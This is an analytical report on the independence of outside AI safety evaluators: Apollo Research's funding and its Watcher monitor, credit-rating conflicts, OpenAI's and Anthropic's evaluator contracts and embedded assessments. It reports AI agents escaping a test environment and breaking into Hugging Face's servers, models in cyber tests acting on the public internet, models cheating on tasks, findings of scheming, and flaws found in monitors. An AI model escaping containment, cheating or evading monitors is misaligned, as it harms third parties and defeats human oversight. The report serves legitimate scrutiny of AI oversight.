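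A larger board would not necessarily help Apollo's mission director. With five directors, he would need two allies to block a proposal instead of one. With six, the two mission directors could block a proposal with one ally by forcing a tie, but would need two allies to pass anything. Apollo has announced few powers for mission directors and did not specify who can appoint or dismiss them. Shareholders normally do both unless the charter provides otherwise. Luthien, another AI safety group that is converting to a PBC, has protected the role better by writing it into its charter and giving a separate "Mission Guardian Entity" the power to elect the director, but it has put off the appointment with no deadline.

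Weiss (2026), writing in a law journal, doubts that mission-protecting structures at AI start-ups do much for the public, because outside decision-makers often lack the leverage or expertise to counterbalance founders and investors. A small piece of evidence from the market fits this view. A founder of Fulcrum Research, another safety start-up, commented under an essay by Apollo's chief executive that no seed investor had seemed to care that Fulcrum was a public benefit corporation. Investors might have cared more if they had expected the legal form to cost them money. Apollo said it was working on further governance mechanisms.

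### Fees at market rates

Two months before the conversion, Apollo published its conflict-of-interest rules in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Apollo generally asks the organisations it works for to pay fair market value. It does not accept work if the pay depends on the outcome or the work would misrepresent its research. It takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Any employee with a financial interest in such an organisation may not take part in evaluating it.

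Charging the market price makes sense because a developer that paid far more would be giving Apollo a disguised gift, and if developers paid far less, Apollo's donors would be subsidising some of the richest companies in the world. But few organisations sell this work and their contracts are mostly private, so outsiders cannot tell what the market price is. Apollo's published rules also don't commit it to disclosing its fees or how much of its income comes from each developer. Like Harrow, Apollo could charge a fixed fee for every job and still worry about getting the next contract.

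Apollo presents the fees as part of building an industry. It argues that evaluators should receive fair pay, as people who do similar work in established industries do, at least until better mechanisms exist. Marius Hobbhahn, its chief executive, made a broader case for profit-making safety companies in *The case for AGI safety products* (2026), a personal essay paired with the conversion announcement. He expected that largely automated safety research could use $10 million to $100 million of computing in 2026 or 2027, and guessed that venture capital moves faster than philanthropy. He noted that the most influential players in almost every field have been companies and governments, rarely nonprofits. IT security is worth about 5–10% of the IT market, and if AI safety grows into a market of similar proportions, he wants its leading companies to belong to people who understand extreme risks.

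Hobbhahn thinks such people are scarce and work mostly at nonprofits or frontier developers, so companies interested only in profit would struggle to build good tools. A mission-driven company could pay these people more than a small charity could. These are good arguments for a larger Apollo, and more money would probably make its tests more accurate. But they are weaker arguments for taking that money from the companies it tests, since investors or customers who use AI systems could supply it instead. Hobbhahn says the case for a business holds only where the customer's demands also increase safety. A developer that buys an evaluation may want a thorough test, but it may also want a reassuring paragraph for its system card.

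### When bond issuers began to pay

A bond rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. In 1909 John Moody published a book that gave letter grades to most listed American railroad bonds, and investors bought such publications to guide their choices. *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2023) found that public information largely explained Moody's grades. Even so, when he rated a bond lower than its market price implied, its yield rose, meaning investors wanted a higher return for holding it.

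Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings in 1970, and its rival Standard & Poor's followed in July 1974. The usual explanation is that photocopiers made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying for them, while issuers were willing to pay because a rating helped them sell bonds. AI evaluators have a similar problem. Anyone can read a published safety finding for free, and the developer is often the only party with both the money and a commercial reason to pay for it.

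*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the ratings that Moody's and S&P gave to the same bonds. During the four years when only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. Because both agencies were rating the same bonds, a general improvement in companies' finances could not explain why S&P caught up.

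The study covered corporate bonds issued from 1971 to 1978. Jiang and colleagues estimated that S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a full category. This cut the yield by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974, worth over $222,000 in 2010. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating. The study does not prove that the new ratings were wrong, since S&P could have been too strict when investors paid. But that would not easily explain why it became more generous only where its conflict of interest was greatest.

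Other research suggests that the first fee is only part of the problem. *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) found that firms with longer relationships with an agency had better ratings than similar firms, but did not default less often. The benefit was larger among firms with more reason to manipulate the information they supplied or to pressure the agency. The agency's owners can matter too. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) studied 2001 to 2010, after Moody's had sold shares to the public. Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors together held about 23.5% of Moody's. Relative to S&P, Moody's gave more favourable ratings to important companies in which those two investors also held shares.

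The best-known failure involved securities built from home loans. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which the US Congress set up to investigate the 2008 crisis, reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 later lost that grade. Moody's employees testified that after the agency became a listed company, its managers pushed them to pursue revenue and market share. Fees were one cause of the failure, and another was that the agencies' models underestimated how many house prices could fall together.

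The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends the issuer-pays model, arguing that it gives investors a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It points out that even among mortgage securities in 2008 and 2009, higher-rated ones defaulted less often over ten years. That shows that the agencies put securities in roughly the right order, but they could still have rated nearly all of them too high. An AI evaluator could make the same mistake by correctly finding one model safer than another when neither was safe enough to release.

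Charging investors again would not clearly solve the problem. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors must hold more capital against low-rated bonds, so they benefit when a high-yielding bond gets a generous rating. This suggests that having users pay for a judgement also creates a bias if a rule makes a favourable judgement valuable to them.

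After the crisis, Congress kept the issuer-pays model but tried to limit its effects through regulation. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created an office in the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, to examine the rating agencies every year. It also made agencies review ratings by analysts who had left to work for the companies they rated, and told federal bodies to stop relying on ratings in their rules. In 2014 the SEC barred agencies from issuing a rating if anyone who helped decide it also took part in sales. The Senate had voted to have a board choose the agency for some complex securities, but the final law required only a study of the idea, and issuers still choose who rates them.

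### How far the comparison holds

Like the rating agencies, Apollo needs repeat business. Its recruitment notice *Apollo Research AI safety evals is hiring across evals* describes evaluation campaigns every couple of weeks on models from the major labs. Close contact helps the testers understand the models, but developers also learn from it what Apollo looks for, much as Mählmann suspects that issuers learn to game their raters. The evidence on Moody's shareholders also suggests a gap in Apollo's published rules. Apollo will not take investment from a company it evaluates, but the rules do not cover an investor that owns shares in both.

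In some ways Apollo's position is harder than a rating agency's. S&P can charge thousands of issuers, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, so losing one could cost Apollo a large part of its evaluation income. Bonds also default often enough for researchers to check ratings against results, as Mählmann did, but nobody can do that for an opinion that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. If fees made Apollo slightly too lenient, people might not notice for years, or until there was an accident.

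Other differences from the rating agencies favour Apollo. A better bond rating saved the issuer a predictable sum, whereas a favourable evaluation brings a developer no fixed reward. The critical essay *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* makes a related objection, that Apollo's plan for impact assumes regulations requiring outside audits and action on worrying results, and that no such regulations exist. A reader replied in the comments that evaluators had helped to bring about new AI laws in Europe and several American states. If the laws become stricter, Apollo's findings will matter more, and developers will have more reason to press for favourable ones. Apollo itself wants white-box evaluations to become "eventually required", which would bring its position closer to that of the rating agencies.

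Apollo's early results also don't show the steady generosity that Jiang and colleagues found. In 2024 it tested OpenAI's o1 model before release and published a paper alongside the system card, concluding that several frontier models were capable of scheming. Journalists covered the findings widely. This counts in Apollo's favour, but the direction of any bias is harder to predict because a developer may sometimes welcome a frightening result, as Leicht argued, whereas an issuer nearly always wants a higher grade.

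### Selling a monitor as well

Apollo's product gives it a reason to lean towards alarm in its findings. Apollo launched Watcher with the networking company Tailscale on 17 February 2026, according to its *All Monitoring Papers*. Watcher checks what a coding agent is about to do, blocks risky actions and keeps a record for the customer's security team. It works with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, according to Apollo's *Watcher is now self-serve*. Companies buy such a tool because they don't fully trust the agents, and Apollo's findings about Anthropic's and OpenAI's models affect that trust.

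The developers also build their own monitors. In *Apollo Research is hiring across Watcher product engineering*, Apollo reported that it had successfully red-teamed Anthropic's auto mode, attacking it to find weaknesses. Auto mode decides which of an agent's actions can go ahead without the user's approval. Apollo planned more such campaigns with several labs. Finding a flaw in auto mode is Apollo's job as a tester, but it also gives Claude Code users a reason to buy Watcher. Even if Apollo's fee for the test is fixed, as its policy requires, its later sales still depend on the result.

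Apollo's policy predates Watcher and does not deal with this conflict. It bars grants and investments from companies under evaluation, but a payment from OpenAI for its own engineers to use Watcher would be neither. Separating the testers from the sales staff, as the SEC requires of rating agencies, would help. Apollo said in January that it was setting up a separate product team. But according to Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), the research and product halves of the monitoring team "feed into each other", and the hiring notice presents the auto mode test as part of the monitoring research.

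Hobbhahn had anticipated some of this in his essay. He warned that a safety company could get "pulled sideways" by more profitable work, for example if developers were too small a market and it turned to ordinary businesses whose needs had less to do with extreme risks. He also worried about motivated reasoning, because a company can nearly always argue that a profitable choice will help safety in the long run. His main answer was that monitors built for today's agents should also help control more powerful ones, though he admitted that nobody had yet verified this in practice. He relied on the founders' motives to keep the company on course, and did not discuss what Apollo should do when it was also assessing a Watcher customer or a competitor's monitor.

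Apollo publishes its monitoring research so that AI companies can improve their own systems, which it would have less reason to do if it cared only about selling Watcher. In September 2026 it also called for public reports on assessments done inside developers. But the conflict is becoming more immediate. In November Apollo agreed to a four-month assessment inside OpenAI, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz 2026) quotes terms that include access to OpenAI's monitoring systems. Apollo will therefore judge how well OpenAI monitors its models while selling other companies a tool for monitoring OpenAI's coding agent. It could start to address this by disclosing, in each assessment, whether the developer buys Watcher and whether anyone on the assessment team also works on it.

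## Contracts for outside assessors at OpenAI and Anthropic

Apollo's team will work inside OpenAI and METR's researchers work inside Anthropic, each under a separate contract. An evaluator's legal form and funding affect how much it wants to please a developer, but the contract determines which systems its staff can access, whom they can question and what they can publish. Outsiders mostly had to guess at such terms until OpenAI published some of them in November 2025. Over the next year, a series of security incidents led both companies to promise much better terms.

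### What OpenAI asked its testers to sign

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) ends with excerpts from the company's agreements with organisations that test its models before release. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so individual evaluators may have negotiated different terms. The agreements call the evaluator the "Supplier", a term that would also fit an ordinary vendor.

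Under these agreements, confidential information includes anything the evaluator learns on the job about OpenAI's business, finances, customers, technology or research, which most companies would ask for. It also includes whatever the evaluator produces during the work and the terms of the agreement, so an evaluator that signed could not tell its readers what those terms were. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing parts of its agreements.

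Unreleased models have their own definition. Everything such a model outputs is confidential, and so is anything the evaluator discovers by using it. A model counts as unreleased if the public cannot use it on the date when the evaluator proposes to publish, so results can leave this category once the model is released. But the definition applies separately to each version and snapshot of a model, and evaluators often learn most from a version that is never released. Suppose Harrow tests a model in March both with and without its safeguards, and the developer releases the safeguarded version in April. By May, the definition no longer makes Harrow's results on the released version confidential, but it still covers the results on the other version. One of the excerpts lets confidentiality lapse after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then few people would be interested in what the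 model could do.

The publication clause lets the evaluator use its results for research, teaching and academic papers. The evaluator may not use them commercially or reveal confidential information without prior written permission, and it must submit any publication to OpenAI for written approval. The excerpt gives OpenAI no deadline and no list of acceptable reasons for refusing. In the accompanying post, OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it names reports by METR, Apollo and the security company Irregular that were published after such a check. These reports are evidence that OpenAI does approve publications, but they don't show what the drafts looked like. An evaluator would also have trouble holding OpenAI to review criteria described in a blog post.

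Evaluators may also disclose what a law or court requires, as long as they try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. The excerpts contain no exception for evaluators that want to warn a regulator without being asked, although whistleblower laws might protect some of their staff.

METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is an example of how the approval rule worked in practice. In a note on independence above the evaluation, METR (2026) disclosed that it had worked under a standard NDA and that OpenAI's "comms and legal team required review and approval of this post". A lawyer can judge whether a paragraph gives away a trade secret, but it is harder to see what a communications team adds to that judgement, since its job is to look after the company's reputation.

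OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, as direct payment, free model use or both, though some decline it. The AI Evaluator Forum, the body of outside evaluators, has a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum terms for independence, access and transparency and prohibits pay that depends on the findings. OpenAI's offer meets that rule because it never ties payment to the results. A requirement that the developer approve the text is much harder to reconcile with any standard of independence. METR's Frontier Risk Report, for which the companies gave up approval of the public text, was an early use of AEF-1. The biosecurity group SecureBio and the research group Transluce were also early adopters.

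OpenAI can also influence evaluators through advice on method. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026), it asked evaluators who measure a model's abilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding tool, and offered guidance on getting the strongest performance. The advice is mostly sound. Poor tools make a model look weaker than it is, so following the advice would make OpenAI's models look more dangerous. OpenAI also recommended that evaluators report how often a model cheated, and cited a METR test of GPT-5.4 in which removing the cheated successes cut the estimated length of task the model could handle from about 13 hours to about 6. Still, a developer that supplies the model, tools, guidance and approval is involved in every stage of its own evaluation.

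### The incidents of summer 2026

In July, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research institute GovAI, describes the terms. The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and there was so much material that they had to leave substantial parts of the analysis to AI agents that often made mistakes. OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the engagement.

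METR and Redwood nevertheless published a detailed report in late August. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), it clarified the scale of the attack and how far the agents had misbehaved. So wide redaction rights did not stop the evaluators from publishing damaging findings. But OpenAI had already admitted the incident and had strong reasons to look open about it, which a company with an undisclosed problem would lack.

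The same two groups were also reviewing how OpenAI monitors its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August. OpenAI gave them access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, but escorted them on site and lent them devices that never left the building. They found several new weaknesses. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive details. The evaluators could not independently tell readers about redactions, as METR had been free to do in some earlier evaluations. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws affecting its live safeguards, but they had not verified this.

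On 4 August OpenAI (2026) reported two more incidents, both during cybersecurity tests that outsiders had run on its models with reduced safeguards. The British AI Security Institute had given the models internet access to make its test realistic. Irregular had meant to keep its test offline but connected it to the internet by mistake. In both cases models went beyond the test and acted on the public internet. The Institute counted 19 such events, two involving an OpenAI model and the rest a model from another developer, and contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it.

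Until an evaluator's test got loose, the main security argument against deep access had been that an evaluator might leak something. OpenAI promised to review how it identifies risky tests, when it agrees to internet access or lowered safeguards, and how it expects testers to isolate, monitor and stop a test. The review is sensible, but it covers the settings that evaluators most need to find out what a model can do, and OpenAI's own agents had caused the most serious incident.

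### The pledges of September

Anthropic had already tried embedded evaluation on a small scale in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. The employee found several weaknesses that the company had not known about, and Anthropic fixed one in less than a day. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. The agreement covered a single engagement, and plans for another were only tentative.

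On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier" that companies should slow the rate at which they improve their models, citing the growing role of AI in AI research and the attack on Hugging Face. Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) notes that an Anthropic researcher had resigned over safety days earlier. Two parts of Amodei's plan depended on governments or rival companies, but Anthropic committed on its own to the third. The Tribune's *Must slow the pace down* (2026) quotes his promise of "permanent, employee-level access" for outside evaluators, who would check whether the company followed its safety measures, report on incidents and assess models' alignment during training.

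Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that evaluators would have desks, badges, company laptops and direct access to employees, with permissions like those of Anthropic's internal risk teams. They would publish without Anthropic's editorial control, and Anthropic could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Infobae's writer called this a serious measure that no other laboratory had taken, but noted that it lets others check what Anthropic does and does not slow anything down. Anthropic was also preparing a very large share sale, so it stood to gain from looking trustworthy.

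Amodei listed four kinds of material that Anthropic could redact: security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive and confidential to third parties. "Commercially sensitive" could be a wide category. For example, Anthropic could not remove a finding that a monitoring system misses a third of bad behaviour just because it is unfavourable, but it might call the finding commercially sensitive because a competitor could use it to sell against Claude. The ban on removing findings for being unfavourable helps only if someone other than Anthropic can judge whether a finding is commercially sensitive or merely unfavourable.

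Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" for independent evaluators later the same day. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

Six days later the evaluators replied with terms of their own. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter with more than 100 signatories, among them the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It sets five minimum conditions:

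- Evaluators must keep full editorial control and disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. No frontier developer may own or govern them, give them other significant business or make any reward depend on their findings.
- A company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They need unfiltered contact with the company's board, and the company may redact only within a time limit and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
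- The company may not retaliate against evaluators for awkward findings. They need protection from lawsuits and funding that will survive an unwelcome report.
- Evaluators' access should match that of senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including frank one-to-one conversations with staff.

Several signatories belong to organisations that could win such work. Jacob Steinhardt heads Transluce and Charles Foster works on policy at METR, and both organisations signed agreements with OpenAI two months later. Steinhardt and Foster signed in a personal capacity, but their organisations would gain from more access and more secure funding. The conditions on ownership, side business and disclosure would, however, cost some evaluators money.

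The letter's grounds for redaction are narrower than Amodei's, with no general exemption for commercial sensitivity. Unlike his promise, it also covers how an evaluator stays solvent after a report that its host dislikes. Anthropic could honour all of his terms and still choose a different evaluator next year.

OpenAI then joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company described its commitment as agreeing "to independent assessments of our safety controls". An assessment by an outside team with a fixed task could meet that commitment, but would not necessarily fulfil a promise to give assessors access like an employee's.

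### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also taken part in it. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for a deliberate slowdown of AI development.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, orally and without details, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. In his full post, reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he added that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that in his exit call the company had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he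 denied ever sharing its intellectual property. OpenAI gave Wang a different reason, that she had opened an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and had not been able to get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI rejected their account. It told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Outsiders cannot settle who is right, because OpenAI has not published evidence against the three, perhaps for good legal reasons, and METR, which might have known something about the conversations, declined to comment.

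The dismissals could harm evaluators even if OpenAI was entirely in the right. An embedded evaluator depends on employees to tell it where the problems are, and Korbak, who had done this most visibly, said he had lost his job for it. Other employees with concerns may decide it is safer to say nothing, even if they don't believe him. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes Pamela Mishkin, formerly of OpenAI, who argued that embedded evaluation needs safety researchers with clear lines of trust to both executives and evaluators.

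The three wrote to OpenAI's safety leadership, asking the company to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, preserve its ability to monitor its models and keep supporting open discussion between its safety researchers and others. They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety groups, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". An OpenAI research leader told staff that the company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

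### The agreements of November

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in "Our first phase of embedded assessments". The four organisations would receive access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needed. This could include saved versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the staff responsible.

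Apollo's task is the most precisely defined. Six of its staff will spend four months examining four claims: that training did not reward models for undermining their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports, one on training and one on the other three claims. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it just because it looks bad.

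METR planned two assessments. In one, it will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, for misbehaviour that the company's own tests may have missed. OpenAI chose the run, but METR sets its own priorities within it, so it can investigate unexpected findings without first showing that they relate to an agreed claim. The agreement for the other assessment, on monitoring, was still preliminary. Transluce will examine the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on its models late in training and look for what they leave out.

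The terms Apollo announced are much better than the 2025 clauses. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but may not request redactions because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, which METR and Redwood could not do freely after their summer review. The earlier clause required written approval for the whole text, whereas OpenAI can now object only to particular facts.

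Apollo also cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

The rule guards against employees who misremember, exaggerate or pass on gossip, and a good reporter would also want a second source. Its effect depends on what else the evaluator can see. Suppose an engineer tells Harrow's lead tester that a monitor was switched off for a weekend in August. If the agreed period covers the August logs, he can check them and print the finding. If it doesn't, he has to ask the developer to confirm its own lapse. If the developer declines, Harrow reports that it could not confirm something an employee said, and its readers can't tell whether anything serious happened that weekend.

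The developer also controls which employees the evaluator meets. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can propose names. If someone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An approved list answers part of the dismissed employees' letter, since the people on it know that they may talk. Everybody else knows that the company will be involved if they speak to an evaluator, which is likely to deter those with something to say that their managers don't want to hear.

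No figures were published for the 2025 offer of payment, and the new announcements gave none that would let readers compare the four organisations. As a general policy, METR refuses payment from developers but accepts free use of their models, while Apollo charges what it considers the market rate. Six people working for four months is two years of one person's work, which is a very small expense for OpenAI but a substantial contract for Apollo.

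### Goodfire as assessor and supplier

Goodfire is harder to describe as an outside assessor. The company sells tools for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, and will use its own platform to monitor and debug training runs at OpenAI. It will publish some of its findings, but OpenAI named its own researchers as the main audience. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work, though he was glad OpenAI was getting the help.

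The companies had also discussed an acquisition. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reported that OpenAI's leaders, including Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times over the summer as staff tried to understand the security breaches. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese summary of that report, says that a senior OpenAI executive proposed either buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion or doing business with it in another way. That price was more than four times Goodfire's $1.25 billion valuation in February, when it raised $150 million. Goodfire's managers concluded that the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold to several AI developers.

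Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, had put $1 million into Goodfire in 2025, its first direct investment in another start-up. The stake is small and probably gives Anthropic little influence, but Anthropic would benefit from reports of OpenAI's failures. Goodfire also has a customer that recently wanted to buy it. That relationship is the bigger problem under the Forum's conditions, because an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the developer. Goodfire's refusal to sell is some evidence that it values independence, though the reported reason was that other developers would pay for its tools too.

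None of this makes Goodfire's work less useful to OpenAI, because finding a fault in a training run makes the model safer whether or not the engineer who found it could have published it. But readers who see four names under the heading "embedded assessments" may count four independent judgements, when Goodfire's contribution is closer to consultancy.

### What Anthropic has agreed

Anthropic's October agreement with METR follows Amodei's pledge fairly closely, both on contact with staff and on publication.

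| Arrangement | Access | Control of publication | What readers learn about redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 clauses | Tests before a model's release | OpenAI approves the text in writing | The contract terms are themselves confidential |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | Two escorted researchers for three weeks, with some staff | A broad summary, which OpenAI can redact | The evaluators cannot disclose redactions independently |
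| Apollo at OpenAI, agreed November 2026 | Six people for four months, with staff whom OpenAI selects | Apollo publishes, and OpenAI can redact confidential facts | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |
| METR at Anthropic, agreed October 2026 | Six people with ongoing access and open conversation with staff | METR publishes, and Anthropic can redact on narrow grounds | METR can comment on them |
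| The Forum's letter, September 2026 | The same as senior staff doing similar work | The evaluator has full editorial control, with redaction limited in time and purpose | The evaluator is open about its terms and access |

The two developers differ most on assessors' conversations with staff, which Anthropic allows by default, while OpenAI starts from a list. OpenAI does better on variety of assessors, because it chose four organisations and Anthropic's October announcement concerned one. METR is very well qualified, but its staff have their own habits of thought and, by METR's account, friends at the companies. A second evaluator without such ties might notice different things.

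Anthropic's promise also lasts only as long as the company is willing to keep it. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reprints a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. One is that the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped earlier unilateral commitments to slow or stop development if the company could not give enough assurance about the risks. In reply, Amodei pointed to sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, such as delaying a model and supporting California's AI safety law. Anthropic has made real sacrifices for safety but has also withdrawn a promise when circumstances changed, so it could either keep or abandon its agreement with METR.

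### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Most of OpenAI's critics do not object to the four assessments themselves, but say Altman promised something else. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, told NPR, in a report carried by Boise State Public Radio, that the scopes were very narrow. She said only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all, and none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. She asked listeners to imagine being an employee who could discuss the company only with approved colleagues. Korbak called the September promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI's announcement linked the assessments to the White House accord without mentioning Altman's pledge. He suspected that the weaker commitment was replacing the stronger one, though he hoped he was wrong.

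OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and can get statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said the assessors had "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use".

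OpenAI's spokespeople left out several points in its favour. Six outsiders cannot examine a whole company in four months. A team testing four specific claims will probably reach an answer, while a team with a general invitation might produce a long list of impressions. The old worry that evaluators will pass secrets to rivals also applies, because Apollo and METR both work with several developers. Slack would be particularly awkward to share because it mixes safety discussions with personal information and company strategy. Employees who know that outsiders are reading may move to another channel, a risk that Charnock and colleagues raise themselves. Mowshowitz, among the sharpest critics, began by welcoming credible partners and valuable investigations that nobody had forced on OpenAI.

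These are good reasons for a company to start small, but they were equally good on 12 September, when Altman chose the words "employee-like". An employee does not need permission to talk to a colleague, and can read more than the documents relevant to four agreed claims. So the critics are right that OpenAI has not done what Altman promised. OpenAI called this a first phase, and the terms of the next one, especially those on conversations with staff, will be better evidence of whether it will keep the promise than anything either side has said.

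### Disagreements about design

Supporters of embedded evaluation disagree about what it should involve. Charnock and colleagues want it to be continuous, because companies change their models and monitoring so often that a good report can go out of date within weeks. Continuous evaluation also lets evaluators check whether promised fixes work, and the two sides don't have to negotiate again after each incident. METR has this kind of arrangement at Anthropic. However, evaluators who spend a year in a company's office may stop noticing what a newcomer would find strange, and Charnock and colleagues suggest that non-embedded evaluators periodically review their findings.

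The paper also proposes rotating evaluators and requiring a waiting period before they join a company they have assessed or one of its competitors. American nuclear inspectors, bank supervisors and auditors face similar rules. But AI has few qualified people to rotate, and the paper accepts that excluding everyone with past ties to a developer would be impractical. The waiting period would not address the grievances or loyalties of people who come from developers, such as METR's Joe Benton, who left Anthropic saying he wanted to hold AI companies accountable.

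How much of training outsiders should see is less settled. Apollo argues, in work that Charnock and colleagues cite, that this access need not burden developers much. Training data are commercially sensitive mainly in bulk, so a sample reveals little, and evaluators can query partly trained models over an ordinary connection while training continues. As a first step, evaluators could give developers their tests to run. That would be the easiest arrangement for the developer but the riskiest for the evaluator, because the company being examined would see the questions. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI goes further by letting Apollo's team query the intermediate versions itself.

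Charnock and colleagues propose that developers grant any request for relevant information unless they have a specific reason to refuse, which they should share with the evaluator. At OpenAI, evaluators start with a defined scope and have to ask for anything beyond it. The difference matters most for problems nobody expected. METR's researcher at Anthropic found weaknesses that would have been "highly non-obvious" to someone who did not know the company's systems in detail, and nobody could have listed them in a contract beforehand.

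Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter, and that the developer reply, explaining which recommendations it will adopt and why it rejects the others. They also discuss an exit clause that would let the developer block publication of the findings as long as the public learned that a review had taken place. This might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would also let the company advertise a review whose conclusions the public could not read. They warn that readers could mistake participation for good practice.

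The developers' lawyers also worry that documents given to an evaluator may become easier for a court to obtain. OpenAI faced this risk in November, when California sued it over its security incidents in the same week that it announced the assessments. A company in that position has an incentive to keep uncomfortable facts out of evaluators' notes, and some of its restrictions may come from its lawyers rather than its safety staff. Charnock and colleagues suggest that both sides agree in advance how to respond to legal demands. They also suggest a safe harbour for evaluators who stay within the agreed scope, and a guarantee that the contract does not weaken evaluators' rights as whistleblowers.

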